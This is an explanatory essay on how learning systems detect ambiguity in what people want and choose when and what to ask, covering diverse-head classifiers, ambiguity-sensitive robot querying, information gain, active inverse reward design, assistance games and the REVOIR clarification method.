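When a concept is in the weights of a neural network, nobody can list the hypotheses in advance. A common substitute is to train several networks and see where they disagree. Lee and colleagues explain that this often fails because each network tends to learn the simplest pattern that fits, so they all learn the same one. An earlier proposal on Arbital was to block the concept a system has learned and train it again, to see whether a different concept also fits. Lee and colleagues get a similar effect by training several classifiers at once and penalising them for being alike.

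The running example is a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The system also gets unlabelled photographs from the place where people will use it, and some of those show cows in a desert. The classifiers are separate outputs, called heads, of one shared network. Training pushes each head to label the original photographs correctly. It also pushes the heads' predictions on the unlabelled photographs towards statistical independence, so that one head's prediction reveals little about another's. An optional third term in the training objective keeps the proportion of photographs each head labels as cows near an expected figure, which stops a head from labelling every new photograph a cow.

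Independence works better here than disagreement. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of wanted and unwanted things, with half of each on the floor and half on tables. A head that has learned "on the floor" and a head that has learned "unwanted" agree on half of the items, and one head's output does not help predict the other's. Two heads that gave opposite outputs on every item would disagree more, but both would be using the same feature. Mutual information, which measures how much one output reveals about another, is zero for the first pair and one bit for the opposite pair, the same as for two identical heads.

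Once the heads differ, the system asks a person to label the few unlabelled photographs on which they disagree most, and keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues normally used two heads and 16 labels, though in some experiments a single label was enough. They also suggest showing a person which part of the picture each head relies on and letting her choose between the heads. This is close to asking which category she meant, and it requires no new labels.

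In tests where the misleading feature matched the training labels perfectly, the method did better with 4 labels from the new setting than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. This supports the idea that a few labels help a lot once the system knows which alternatives it has to choose between.

The method depends on which unlabelled examples are available. If none of them shows a cow in a desert, the animal head and the background head give the same answers, and training can't separate them. Similarly, more heads would not help a robot that has never seen lava in any example, labelled or unlabelled. The heads can also differ over something irrelevant, since training rewards independence whether or not the feature matters to anyone.

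It has the same blind spot as the method of Li and colleagues. If the floor head and the unwanted head both classify newspapers as rubbish, newspapers never reach the top of the list of things to ask about. The system then keeps whichever head scores best, even if both are wrong. A low score would be a warning, but the selection rule only compares the heads with each other. Taylor and colleagues note that a system need not represent ambiguity as disagreement between hypotheses. It might instead hold probabilities over the answers to all possible questions, though in practice this would require good approximations.

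### Features that vary too much

Merker and colleagues look for signs of ambiguity in the demonstrations themselves. Their method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, starts from the problem of the coffee cup that passes the laptop at many different distances. With a separate β for each feature, the chance that a person demonstrates a given route is

P(route) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + …)

The laptop's weight w is zero if the teacher doesn't care about it, and its β is zero if she isn't attending to it. Either way the laptop's term vanishes, so the robot can't distinguish the two cases from any number of similar demonstrations. But in both cases the robot can measure that the distance to the laptop varies more than it would if she were controlling that distance.

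How much variation is suspicious depends on the feature. Merker and colleagues therefore simulated teachers who attended to each possible combination of the four features. For each combination, they generated 20 demonstrations, then drew 10 of them at random and calculated how much each feature varied, repeating this 500 times. The results gave two reference distributions for each feature, one for teachers who attended to it and one for teachers who did not.

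The robot then compares the variation in the real demonstrations with both distributions. Suppose the observed variation is 6 times as probable if the teacher neglected the laptop as if they attended to it, but only 0.5 times as probable for the person, 0.2 for the height and 0.1 for the tilt of the cup. The method treats the features as independent and multiplies these ratios to score every possible set of neglected features. If all the sets were equally likely initially, the most probable set contains only the laptop, with a probability of about 43 per cent. The robot acts on this set, even though there is about a 57 per cent chance that it is wrong about at least one feature.

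Next, the robot tells the teacher which feature it is unsure about, using a template such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that focus on that feature. If the teacher cared about the distance all along, she should now control it in her demonstrations.

Finally, the robot fits one set of weights to all the demonstrations. For the original batch, it assigns a low β to the laptop and a high β to everything else, and for the new batch it reverses them. It therefore no longer treats the varying distances in the first batch as evidence that the laptop is unimportant, or a tilted cup in the second as evidence that spills are fine. The researchers tuned the high and low values on simulated feedback.

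The test cannot catch every underspecified feature. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that a feature may also go untaught because it stayed constant in training. But the test treats low variation as a sign of careful attention, and a constant feature doesn't vary at all. For example, everything the parent threw away was on the floor, so the robot would conclude that she was controlling for the floor and would have no reason to ask about the drawing. The methods that look for disagreement would catch this case if they had both meanings available. Features that change together also cause trouble, since a teacher who is careful about one will seem careful about the other.

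### Simulated and real teachers

In the main simulation, a robot arm learned from 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two features, followed by up to five targeted ones. Merker and colleagues then measured the true quality of the 20 test routes that the learned reward rated highest. Whichever single feature the teacher had neglected, the method beat requests about randomly chosen features. Unusually, when the neglected feature was the arm's height, the robot did well before it asked anything, because routes that did well on the other three features tended to keep the cup low anyway. When the teacher had neglected two features, the size of the method's advantage depended on the pair.

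These simulated teachers followed the same noisy-choice model that produced the reference distributions, which favoured the variance test. They also attended to whatever feature the robot named. To see how people would respond, the researchers asked 12 participants to each guide a real robot arm by hand under three conditions. The robot either gave no guidance, first performed the route it currently estimated to be best (a rollout), or named the feature it was uncertain about.

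| | No guidance | After a rollout | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload score | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Participants who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The reward scale runs from 0 to 1 across the test routes, so the improvement with an explanation was about 2 per cent of the range. The explanation was significantly better than both alternatives, but the differences in workload and preference were not significant. Some participants liked the rollout because it gave them a concrete path to correct, although after watching one they often misidentified which feature the robot had wrong.

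The gain in reward depended on the reweighting. Without it, the demonstrations that followed an explanation changed the reward by −0.017, about as bad as in the other two conditions. When all three conditions were reweighted, explanations still did best, but the differences were no longer significant. Merker and colleagues argue that the reweighting is justified only after an explanation, because only then does the robot have information about what the person was attending to. That is reasonable, but it means the study gives good evidence that a robot learns more when it has this information, and much weaker evidence that naming a feature leads people to provide better demonstrations.

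One reason may be that the robot's request was ambiguous. Some participants took the robot's uncertainty about the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved the arm closer to the laptop than before. Others moved the arm as far away as they could. In the laptop task, the standard deviation of the distance feature was 0.137 after an explanation and 0.062 without guidance, while the average hardly changed. The researchers suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour, and say that letting people compare routes or reply in words could resolve ambiguity more efficiently.

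The study did not test whether the robot could find the neglected feature, because the researchers always supplied the right one. It also did not test whether a question can reveal if a person overlooked a feature or did not care about it. The researchers told all the participants that all four features mattered, so nobody was indifferent to the laptop.

### Questions about the wind

A learner that notices ambiguities may notice far too many. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. It doesn't ask whether people need brains until long after its programmers have lost interest. People find it obvious that having a brain matters more than standing on a mountain, but the training data may not show this.

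The parent's lessons have the same problem. Perhaps the wrappers all shared 30 properties, such as being in the kitchen, under electric light, on a weekday, and only one of the 30 matters to her. A learner that asks about the properties in random order will need about 15 questions on average to reach the right one. Both meanings of "rubbish" were easy to consider only because the example left out the other 29 properties. Soares said there might be a compact rule for finding the most likely ambiguities, but left it to further research.

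Merker and colleagues use a language model to filter out irrelevant features. In a second set of simulations, they added an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker to the table. The simulated teacher did not care about any of them, so the robot's distance from each would vary widely and look neglected. Before the variance test, they gave GPT-5.2 a description of the task and asked it, for each feature in turn, whether a typical person would consider that feature necessary. The filter removed the four irrelevant objects, which reduced the number of feature sets the robot had to score from 256 to 16. The robot again did as well as or better than the random alternatives.

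This answers part of the objection. A language model has learned a lot about what people usually care about, so a robot that uses one need not spend a week considering the wind. But the test was easy. It had only eight features, and the task description mentioned a fragile cup that might slip and a person right beside the table, details that point to two of the four features that mattered.

The filter can also only remove features from an existing list. If a robot's list contains wind and elevation but not brains, the robot will discard wind and elevation and still never ask about brains. Everyday tasks involve many uncommon things that nobody thought to list, as the engineer found with lava.

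The phrase "typical person" creates a further difficulty. Merker and colleagues instructed the language model to reject a feature unless a typical person would expect ignoring it to commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome, and to reject it in unclear cases too. This reduces the number of questions, but it can miss what matters to an unusual teacher. If the bowl on the table belonged to her grandmother, she may care about it more than about the laptop, but the robot will not ask because it relies on the language model's evidence about people in general instead of evidence about her.

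Readers of the Arbital entry debated whether such a shortcut is legitimate. One argued that a moderately sophisticated system could predict what a person would say about two rival classifications, so the remaining problem was to make the system care about the answer. Another replied that a system still learning what its user wants cannot assume it has already solved that problem. The first agreed, but thought that easier inferences could guide harder ones if the designers knew how far to trust the easier ones. The filter relies on one of these easier inferences, which seems safe for the coffee cup.

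As a next step, Merker and colleagues propose that the robot name the features it is uncertain about and ask the teacher whether they matter before it requests any demonstrations. The teacher could then overrule the language model when it had kept a feature she does not care about, but she could not restore a feature such as her grandmother's bowl, because the filter would have removed it before the robot wrote its question.

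## Choosing a question that narrows down the reward

A learner that notices an ambiguity can usually ask about it in several ways. The robot that does not know what "rubbish" means could ask the parent about the drawing on the floor, a wrapper on the table, or both at once. Some of these questions would teach it more than others. The usual measure is expected information gain, which is how much the learner expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about the reward.

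### What an answer is expected to reveal

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. If a question has two possible answers, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy of the answer is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 bit if the answers are equally likely and 0 if one of them is certain. The expected information gain of a question is

H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

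H(answer) measures the learner's uncertainty about the teacher's answer. H(answer | w) measures the uncertainty that would remain if her weights were known to be w, and the learner averages this over its posterior. Subtracting that average from H(answer) leaves only the uncertainty from not knowing the reward.

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) explains why this form is convenient. A learner could get the same result by comparing the entropy of its posterior before and after each possible answer. But to compare 1,000 questions with two answers each, it would have to calculate 2,000 new posteriors, while this form needs only the current one.

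The table applies the formula to the parent and her robot, with a probability of one half for each meaning of "rubbish" and β = 1.

| Question to the parent | Uncertainty about her answer (bits) | Uncertainty if the robot knew the reward | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw away this wrapper on the floor, or leave it? | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Which of these two identical wrappers should go? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
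| Throw away the drawing on the floor, or leave it? | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Which should go, the drawing on the floor or the wrapper on the table? | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Whichever meaning the parent has in mind, she can only pick one of the identical wrappers at random. Her answer would be just as unpredictable if the robot knew the reward, so the subtraction brings the question's gain to zero. A learner that considered only its uncertainty about her answer would rate this question as highly as the best one in the table. Houlsby and colleagues note that methods without the subtraction can keep returning to cases where the answers are inherently noisy.

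The best question asks her to choose between the drawing and the wrapper on the table. Under either meaning, her choice can be predicted almost with certainty, and the two predictions are opposite. Houlsby and colleagues describe the goal as finding the question for which the hypotheses give the most different predictions, each with high confidence.

Information gain can also be used to choose questions in ordinary language. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) estimates the necessary probabilities from a language model's own predictions. It reports large improvements over prompting alone in games of Twenty Questions and in finding out what a user prefers. Unlike value of information, information gain doesn't take into account what the learner will do with the answer.

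### A choice between two inferior flights

Inverse reward design interprets a single written reward function in light of the training environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design*, by Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, improves on this by having the learner repeatedly ask the teacher which of a small set of reward functions works best in that environment. The learner chooses each set by its expected information gain.

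The paper's example is a shopping assistant that buys flights for a user called Alice. She likes low prices, but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight leg. Suppose training includes three flights, with details that fit the choices in the example.

| Flight | Stop | Overnight leg | True cost to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | Yes | Yes | 6 + 5 + 3 = 14 |
| $7 | No | Yes | 7 + 3 = 10 |
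| $8 | Yes | No | 8 + 5 = 13 |

Alice first writes a reward function that gives each dollar a weight of −1, and the assistant buys the $6 flight. She then adds a weight of −5 for stops. The assistant buys the $7 flight, which is the best one for her, so she thinks she has finished. She has forgotten about overnight legs, and she had no reminder during training because the assistant never wrongly chose an overnight flight.

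Using inverse reward design, the assistant would not conclude from the missing penalty that Alice is happy to fly overnight, but it could not work out the penalty either. The $7 flight is the best of the three for any overnight penalty below $6, so if she is a reliable designer, her function fits all those penalties equally well. If the assistant later had to choose between an overnight flight for $6 and a daytime flight for $8, both nonstop, it could not determine which she preferred.

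The learner therefore offers her two reward functions that both ignore stops. One counts only the price and would lead the assistant to buy the $6 flight. The other also heavily penalizes an overnight leg and would lead it to buy the $8 flight. Alice wants neither flight, but the $8 one is better for her by 1, so she picks the function with the penalty. Since both flights have a stop and their prices differ by $2, her choice is evidence that avoiding an overnight leg is worth more than $2 to her. The assistant needed to know this to choose between the two nonstop flights.

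A single written function reveals only which behaviour is best in training, whereas comparisons can also reveal how the other options rank. With four reward functions, a perfectly reliable teacher who names the best one can give only four answers. If she compares them in pairs, the learner can find out which of the 24 possible full rankings is correct.

### Small sets and sliders

Mindermann and colleagues call a choice from a small set of reward functions a discrete query. In their main experiments, the learner drew its questions from a pool of 100 functions, which contains about 75 million sets of five. Instead of evaluating them all, it builds a set greedily, which takes at most about 500 evaluations. It starts with a random function, then keeps adding whichever function most increases the expected information gain until the set is full. The learner also computes in advance how the agent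 would behave under each function in the pool, so it does no planning while the teacher waits. The normalising constant that made the original method so slow to compute now has only five terms, one for each function in the set.

Two reward functions that differ in many weights can be hard to compare, because each may be better in some respects. In a feature query, the teacher instead sets one or a few weights, perhaps by moving sliders, while the learner holds the rest fixed. She can watch how each setting changes the agent's behaviour.

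The fixed weights affect what Alice can reveal. Suppose she has a slider for the overnight penalty. If the learner fixes the weight on stops at −5, the assistant buys the $7 flight for any penalty below $6, so she sees no difference between a penalty of $0 and her true penalty of $3. If the learner fixes the weight at 0, the assistant switches from the $6 flight to the $8 flight when the penalty passes $2. She will then move the slider past $2, even though 0 is further than −5 from her true weight on stops.

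Mindermann and colleagues tested both types of question in two simulated domains. In the first, the agent chose from 100 flights with 20 features each. In the second, it moved around a 10-by-10 grid with random walls and 20 hot or cold objects. It had to approach the hot objects and avoid the cold ones. The learner asked up to 20 questions about one training environment, and the researchers then measured the agent's regret in new environments.

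The learner did better in new environments than the original method after as few as five questions, even when it picked its small sets at random. Larger sets did better on the first question because they quickly reveal the best behaviour in training. Comparing inferior options becomes useful only after that. Choosing the questions by information gain improved the results substantially, and the greedy search did as well as a search through 10,000 random sets.

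However, the human was simulated and followed the noisy-choice formula with exactly the β that the learner assumed. The researchers also assumed that large sets are as easy to judge as small ones, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. They left studies with real designers to future work.

Good questions also could not make up for a wrong assumption about the form of the reward. In one test, the true reward included interactions between features. A learner that allowed for interactions could infer them even though all its questions were about simple linear rewards. One that assumed a linear reward became confident but did badly in new environments.

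Like the original method, this one cannot learn about a feature that is absent from training, such as lava. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the robot imagine different environments for its questions, for instance by turning a stretch of grass into gravel. In each environment, the robot samples several sets of weights from its posterior, plans the best route under each, and finds the most informative pair of routes. It then searches for the environment whose pair is most informative. Tung and colleagues report that this produces more accurate rewards from fewer questions than earlier methods. However, the robot can only vary features that its designers made adjustable, so it can only ask about lava if lava is already on its list of terrains.

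### Questions that people can answer

Before information gain became common, robots often chose comparisons by volume removal, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses as possible with each answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) showed that this method can choose questions that users can't answer reliably. Suppose a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and its user is equally likely to prefer any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal may lead it to ask whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would rule out half the range, but she can't tell the two speeds apart.

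A question about 2 and 8 metres per second divides the range at the same point and is much easier to answer. If the reward falls by 1 for each metre per second away from the preferred speed, and β = 1, the expected information gain is about 0.76 bits for the easy question and about 0.007 bits for the hard one.

Bıyık and colleagues also proved that a question with two identical options is optimal under volume removal. The method multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the answer under that hypothesis, and measures how much total probability this removes before rescaling. With identical options, each hypothesis loses half its probability, which is the most that any comparison of two options can remove on average. Rescaling then restores the original probabilities. Bıyık and colleagues argue that the method had worked in practice because its search usually stopped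 at other questions before reaching this one.

They compared the two methods with 15 people in simulations of driving and tossing objects, and with 12 people and a real robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. People found the questions chosen by information gain easier in every task. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those answers.

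Information gain favours easy questions only if the learner can predict what people find easy, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as good as its model of the human. They added an "About Equal" answer for people who see no clear difference. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) also record which pairs of robot gaits a person could not choose between, and use them to train a model that predicts which new pairs the person can judge. Their system asks more often about pairs that the person can probably judge, and rewards the robot for developing gaits that differ clearly from its earlier ones. *DAPPER* needed fewer questions than previous methods, and its advantage was greatest when the gaits were hard to judge.

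There is also an argument for asking about near-ties. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study which pairs of language-model answers to label when the aim is to predict the preferred answer in every pair. Suppose the learner has narrowed the difference in reward to between +2 and +6 for one pair, and between −0.5 and +0.5 for another. The size of the first difference is less certain, but its sign already shows which answer is preferred, so Zhao and Jun would label the second pair next.

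*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a simulated study of a human and a robot, gives this view some support. To reduce its error in predicting preferences to 10 per cent, the learner needed about 958 questions chosen at random, 563 chosen by information gain, or 413 chosen by a method that appeared to gather more data near the point where preferences switch. A learner limited to linear rewards never reached 10 per cent error with that last method.

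Near-ties, however, take many answers to settle. If a person picks the better option only 55 per cent of the time, it takes about 270 independent answers for the majority to be right with 95 per cent probability. A company that pays many people to label data might collect that many, but a household robot can't ask the parent the same question 270 times. When a robot only has to act well, it often doesn't matter which of two nearly equal options it takes.

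### Questions about what the lessons neglected

The formula relies on the learner's own beliefs, so a learner that is confidently wrong will underrate the question it most needs to ask. Suppose a teacher neglected the laptop while she showed a robot how to carry coffee, and the robot is now 98 per cent sure that the laptop doesn't matter to her. It considers asking her to compare two routes that differ only in their distance from the laptop. If the laptop doesn't matter, she will answer at random, so the expected gain is only 0.02 bits, even if her answer would be certain when the laptop does matter. If the robot thought both cases equally likely, the gain would be 0.31 bits.

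In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) therefore correct the robot's beliefs before it asks anything. The robot finds the neglected features as in their earlier method. But it then asks the teacher to compare pairs of routes, which takes less physical effort than giving more demonstrations.

The robot first summarises its posterior as a bell-shaped distribution over the weights. It then divides the features into three blocks and treats each block differently:

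- For features that the demonstrations taught well, it keeps what it learned.
- For neglected features, it discards the estimate and starts again with a flat distribution, so that only the teacher's answers can set their weights.
- For irrelevant features, such as an apple on the table, it concentrates the weights near zero. A language model judges the relevance of each feature ten times, and the more often it judges the feature irrelevant, the tighter the concentration.

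Most of the remaining uncertainty is now about the neglected features, so a robot that chooses questions using the information-gain formula will ask about them without further instruction. As before, the robot can also name the feature it is uncertain about. It then interprets the teacher's answer as a judgment about that feature alone by setting β to zero for all the others.

The researchers simulated a robot arm carrying coffee past a laptop and another carrying a sharp utensil past a stove. In each scene, the teacher neglected one or two of the four relevant features. Averaged over all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the three-block prior without explanations gave a reward score 13.0 per cent higher than standard active learning after 5 questions, and 11.3 per cent higher after 10. A version that only pushed irrelevant features towards zero did better than the standard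 method but worse than the full prior, which suggests that much of the gain came from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected features.

If the robot misclassifies a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards a good estimate and performs worse until the teacher's answers have replaced that estimate.

The researchers also ran the learned routes on a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen, with a box standing in for a cat. When the demonstrations had neglected the distance to the cat, the standard method still brought the knife substantially closer to it than the new method did, even after ten questions.

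In the user study, 12 participants each tried the standard prior and the three-block prior, both with and without explanations. They answered ten questions about each of two coffee tasks. The earlier teaching had neglected the laptop in one task and the person in the other. The three-block prior and the explanations each led to significantly better rewards, and the improvement was largest when the robot used both. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the average workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale. But when participants ranked the four conditions, they did not significantly prefer the ones with explanations.

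The study tested the questions under favourable conditions. The robot always received the correct list of neglected features, and the initial demonstrations came from a simulated teacher. The researchers also told participants to want the mug upright, close to the table, and far from the laptop and the person. The results are good evidence that people can convey a known preference better when the robot says what it is unsure about, but they provide little evidence of how well the whole method would work for people with their own preferences.

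### Answers about one feature at a time

In the simulations, explanations eventually hurt performance. When the demonstrations had neglected one feature, the robot that used both the new prior and explanations improved over the first few questions and then got worse. The standard method's performance levelled off at a lower level with explanations than without them.

This happened because a simulated teacher who focuses on the laptop ignores everything else. Her answers show that she prefers more distance, but not how much cup tilt she would accept to get it. The robot also has no reason to ask, because it assumes she will ignore the cup, so its formula predicts that it would learn nothing from comparing two routes that differ only in tilt.

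Suppose the true weights are 0.8 for keeping the cup upright and 0.6 for distance from the laptop. A detour that gains one unit of distance and loses one unit of uprightness is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the robot should not take it. The method requires the squares of the weights to add up to at most 1. If repeated answers about the laptop push its weight up to 0.9, the weight for the cup can be at most 0.44. The detour then appears to be worth at least 0.46, and the robot tilts the coffee to stay further from the laptop.

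When there were two neglected features, explanations made little difference, perhaps because the teacher then weighed those features against each other when answering. Comparisons that show how to trade off two features can also be rare. In the kitchen, few of the available routes avoided both the cat and the stove, so the robot had few chances to ask about that tradeoff.

Over ten questions in the user study, explanations helped participants even with the standard prior, where the simulation had found a disadvantage. This may be because real people find it harder than a simulated teacher to weigh four features at once, or because the participants did not completely ignore the other features. Still, one participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features herself.

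Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot widen its request as it learns, asking first about the laptop alone and later about the laptop and the cup together. They have not tested when the robot should widen its request, or whether people would find the questions harder if the instructions changed partway through.

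## Deciding whether to ask, act or hold back

Even a well-chosen question takes up some of the teacher's time, so a learner that asks about everything is a nuisance. But if it never asks, it will sometimes make mistakes such as throwing away a child's drawing. To decide when to ask, the learner has to measure the burden on the teacher and the harm from its own mistakes on the same scale.

### The assistance game

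Asking, acting and holding back can all be compared by the teacher's own reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) describe teaching as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward at every step. They named it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and later work usually calls it an assistance game. A parameter θ determines the reward, for example by setting the weights of the features. The human knows θ from the start, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. In each round, both players see the state of the world, choose an action and see what the other did.

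No rule covers teaching or asking, but the human has a reason to teach because a better-informed robot earns more reward for her, and the robot has a reason to learn because its only reward is hers. A question is an action that reduces that reward slightly now and may lead to better actions later. The robot should ask whenever it expects the later gain to exceed the immediate loss.

The game also changes how the human should behave. In the paper's example, she first makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. If θ = 0.52 and she ignores what the robot will do next, she will make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. But everyone with θ above 0.5 would do the same, so the robot will guess that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8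 to her. If she makes one of each, and the robot infers that she values them about equally, it will make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2 more for her in return for the 0.04 she gave up. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that performing a task as well as possible is, in general, not the best way to teach it.

They also prove that the robot can play optimally without remembering the whole history, as long as it keeps its current posterior over θ. This makes the game much easier to solve than most games with hidden information, though still hard. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) note that earlier researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues present the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version in which the human and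 the assistant interact repeatedly. The original game also assumes that the human knows what she wants. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) drop this assumption in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*.

### When a question is worth its cost

For a single decision, we can solve the game by hand. The robot has found the drawing on the floor and can throw it away, leave it, or ask the parent whether it is rubbish. Asking costs her 0.2, and her answer is always right. If p is the probability that the drawing is rubbish, the three options have these values:

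- throw it away: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10) = 11p − 10
- leave it: 0
- ask, then throw it away only if she says it is rubbish: p − 0.2

| Probability that it is rubbish | Throw away | Leave | Ask | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8.9 | 0 | −0.1 | Leave |
| 50% | −4.5 | 0 | 0.3 | Ask |
| 90% | −0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | Ask |
| 99% | 0.89 | 0 | 0.79 | Throw away |

Asking is better than leaving the drawing if p − 0.2 > 0, so p must be above 20 per cent. It is better than throwing the drawing away if p − 0.2 > 11p − 10, so p must be below 98 per cent. The robot should therefore hold back below 20 per cent, ask between 20 and 98 per cent, and act above 98 per cent. The upper limit depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the penalty for wrongly throwing the drawing away were 1 instead of 10, the robot should stop asking at 80 per cent. A worst-case planner like the one that avoided the lava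 would leave the drawing without asking unless p was 100 per cent. In the worst case the parent wants the drawing kept, and the question leaves her 0.2 worse off without changing what the robot does.

At 99 per cent, the answer would improve the expected outcome by only 0.1, which is less than the penalty for asking. But the parent's answer may also apply to later cases. If the robot expected to find two more drawings like this one, the answer would be worth 0.3 in total, and the robot should ask. The calculation assumes that her answer is correct, and an answer that might be wrong is worth less.

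### Information that makes no difference

The value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome before subtracting any penalty for asking. At 90 per cent, the robot's best option without an answer is to leave the drawing, which is worth 0. An answer raises the expected value to 0.9, so the value of information is 0.9.

The robot might also be unsure whether the parent would like a green bin or a blue one, with a probability of one half for each. Her answer would tell it which color she prefers, but wouldn't help it decide what to do with the drawing.

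| Question | Expected information gain | Value of information | Value after the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you prefer a green bin or a blue one? (50/50) | 1 bit | 0 | −0.2 |
| Is this drawing rubbish? (90/10) | 0.47 bits | 0.9 | 0.7 |

A learner that maximises information gain would ask about the bin. It could avoid this mistake by considering only questions about the drawing, but information gain would still be a poor guide to when to ask. The robot is as uncertain when the drawing has a 97 per cent chance of being rubbish as when it has a 3 per cent chance, and an answer would give it 0.19 bits in both cases. At 97 per cent the answer is worth 0.3, because it prevents a rare but serious mistake. At 3 per cent it is worth only 0.03, because the robot was going to leave the drawing anyway. No threshold on uncertainty would make the robot ask only in the first case.

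*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has to choose between two flights on the same airline with different arrival times. Asking the user when she has to arrive can help it choose. If it asks which airline she prefers, it may learn something about her, but nothing that helps with this choice.

### Estimating the value of a question

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) use a language model to estimate the possible meanings of an ambiguous request to a chatbot and the reward for each, since neither is given. Their system, REVOIR, treats the conversation as an assistance game. When the task is to answer an ambiguous question, it goes through four steps at each turn.

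1. The language model proposes five things the user might have meant and scores how well each fits the conversation. After rescaling, the scores serve as the posterior.
2. The model drafts an answer and scores it against each possible intent. The weighted average of these scores is the value of acting now.
3. The model proposes five clarifying questions. For each question and each intent, it simulates the user's reply, updates the posterior, drafts a new answer and scores it. The weighted average, minus the cost to the user of reading the question and writing a reply, is the value of asking.
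4. REVOIR asks the best question if that is worth more than acting now. Otherwise it gives its answer.

Messages are free up to a word limit that the user sets, and beyond it the cost rises with length.

One of the paper's test questions is who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the user means the 1947 film, and the assistant scores 1 for a right answer, scores 0 for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for asking a question. Its expected score is 0.6 if it answers "Edmund Gwenn" and 0.9 if it first asks which film she means, so it should ask.

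That comparison assumes the conversation ends with the assistant's answer, as earlier work on clarification generally did. If the user can reply that she meant the remake, and correcting the assistant also subtracts 0.1, then answering immediately is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. The assistant should now answer first, because asking a question would always subtract 0.1, while a correction would be needed only 40 per cent of the time. REVOIR handles this case by adding the expected benefit of a correction to the value of acting.

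The same reasoning applies to the drawing if the parent can get it back. If she could retrieve it from the bin at a total loss of 0.5, then at 90 per cent confidence throwing it away would be worth 0.85, more than the 0.7 for asking. But she would have to notice that it was gone, and if the robot had shredded it, her correction would come too late.

REVOIR evaluates questions only one step ahead, a limitation that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge. If neither of two answers would help on its own but having both would settle the decision, it assigns no value to asking for either.

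### Tests of REVOIR

The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several valid interpretations, and a language model graded the final answers from 0 to 1. The differences were small. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, an agent that asked no questions scored 0.49, and one that had seen the correct answer scored 0.62. REVOIR's best score was 0.55, with an average of 5.6 questions. A version that maximised information gain asked up to 9 questions and never reached 0.54. But an ordinary agent that reasoned in words before each step, without explicitly calculating value, scored 0.54 with 3.8 questions.

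REVOIR's advantage was clearer when users could correct its answers. With the loosest word limit, it asked 2.6 questions instead of 5.6, users made an average of 1.3 corrections, and its score rose slightly. The information-gain version still asked about 8.5 questions. With the strictest limit, REVOIR asked half as many questions as it had without corrections, but its questions and the users' corrections together slightly outnumbered the questions it had asked before.

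Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested the ordinary agents with GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort raised above "low". The agents asked very few questions, and their answers did not improve consistently. Two other models showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether they need more information.

When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions. Its answer to the question about Santa named actors from five versions of the story. Covering every interpretation raised the score because the grading did not penalise length. Such answers may suit someone using a search engine, but a robot has to choose between actions such as keeping a drawing and throwing it away.

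The second test, ADAPT, simulates household cooking for users with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the percentage of preferences that the final result satisfies. In the table, familiar users are those whose profiles were available as training data or examples.

| Method | Familiar users | New users | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
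| Policy fine-tuned to ask questions | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
| Agent told every preference | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

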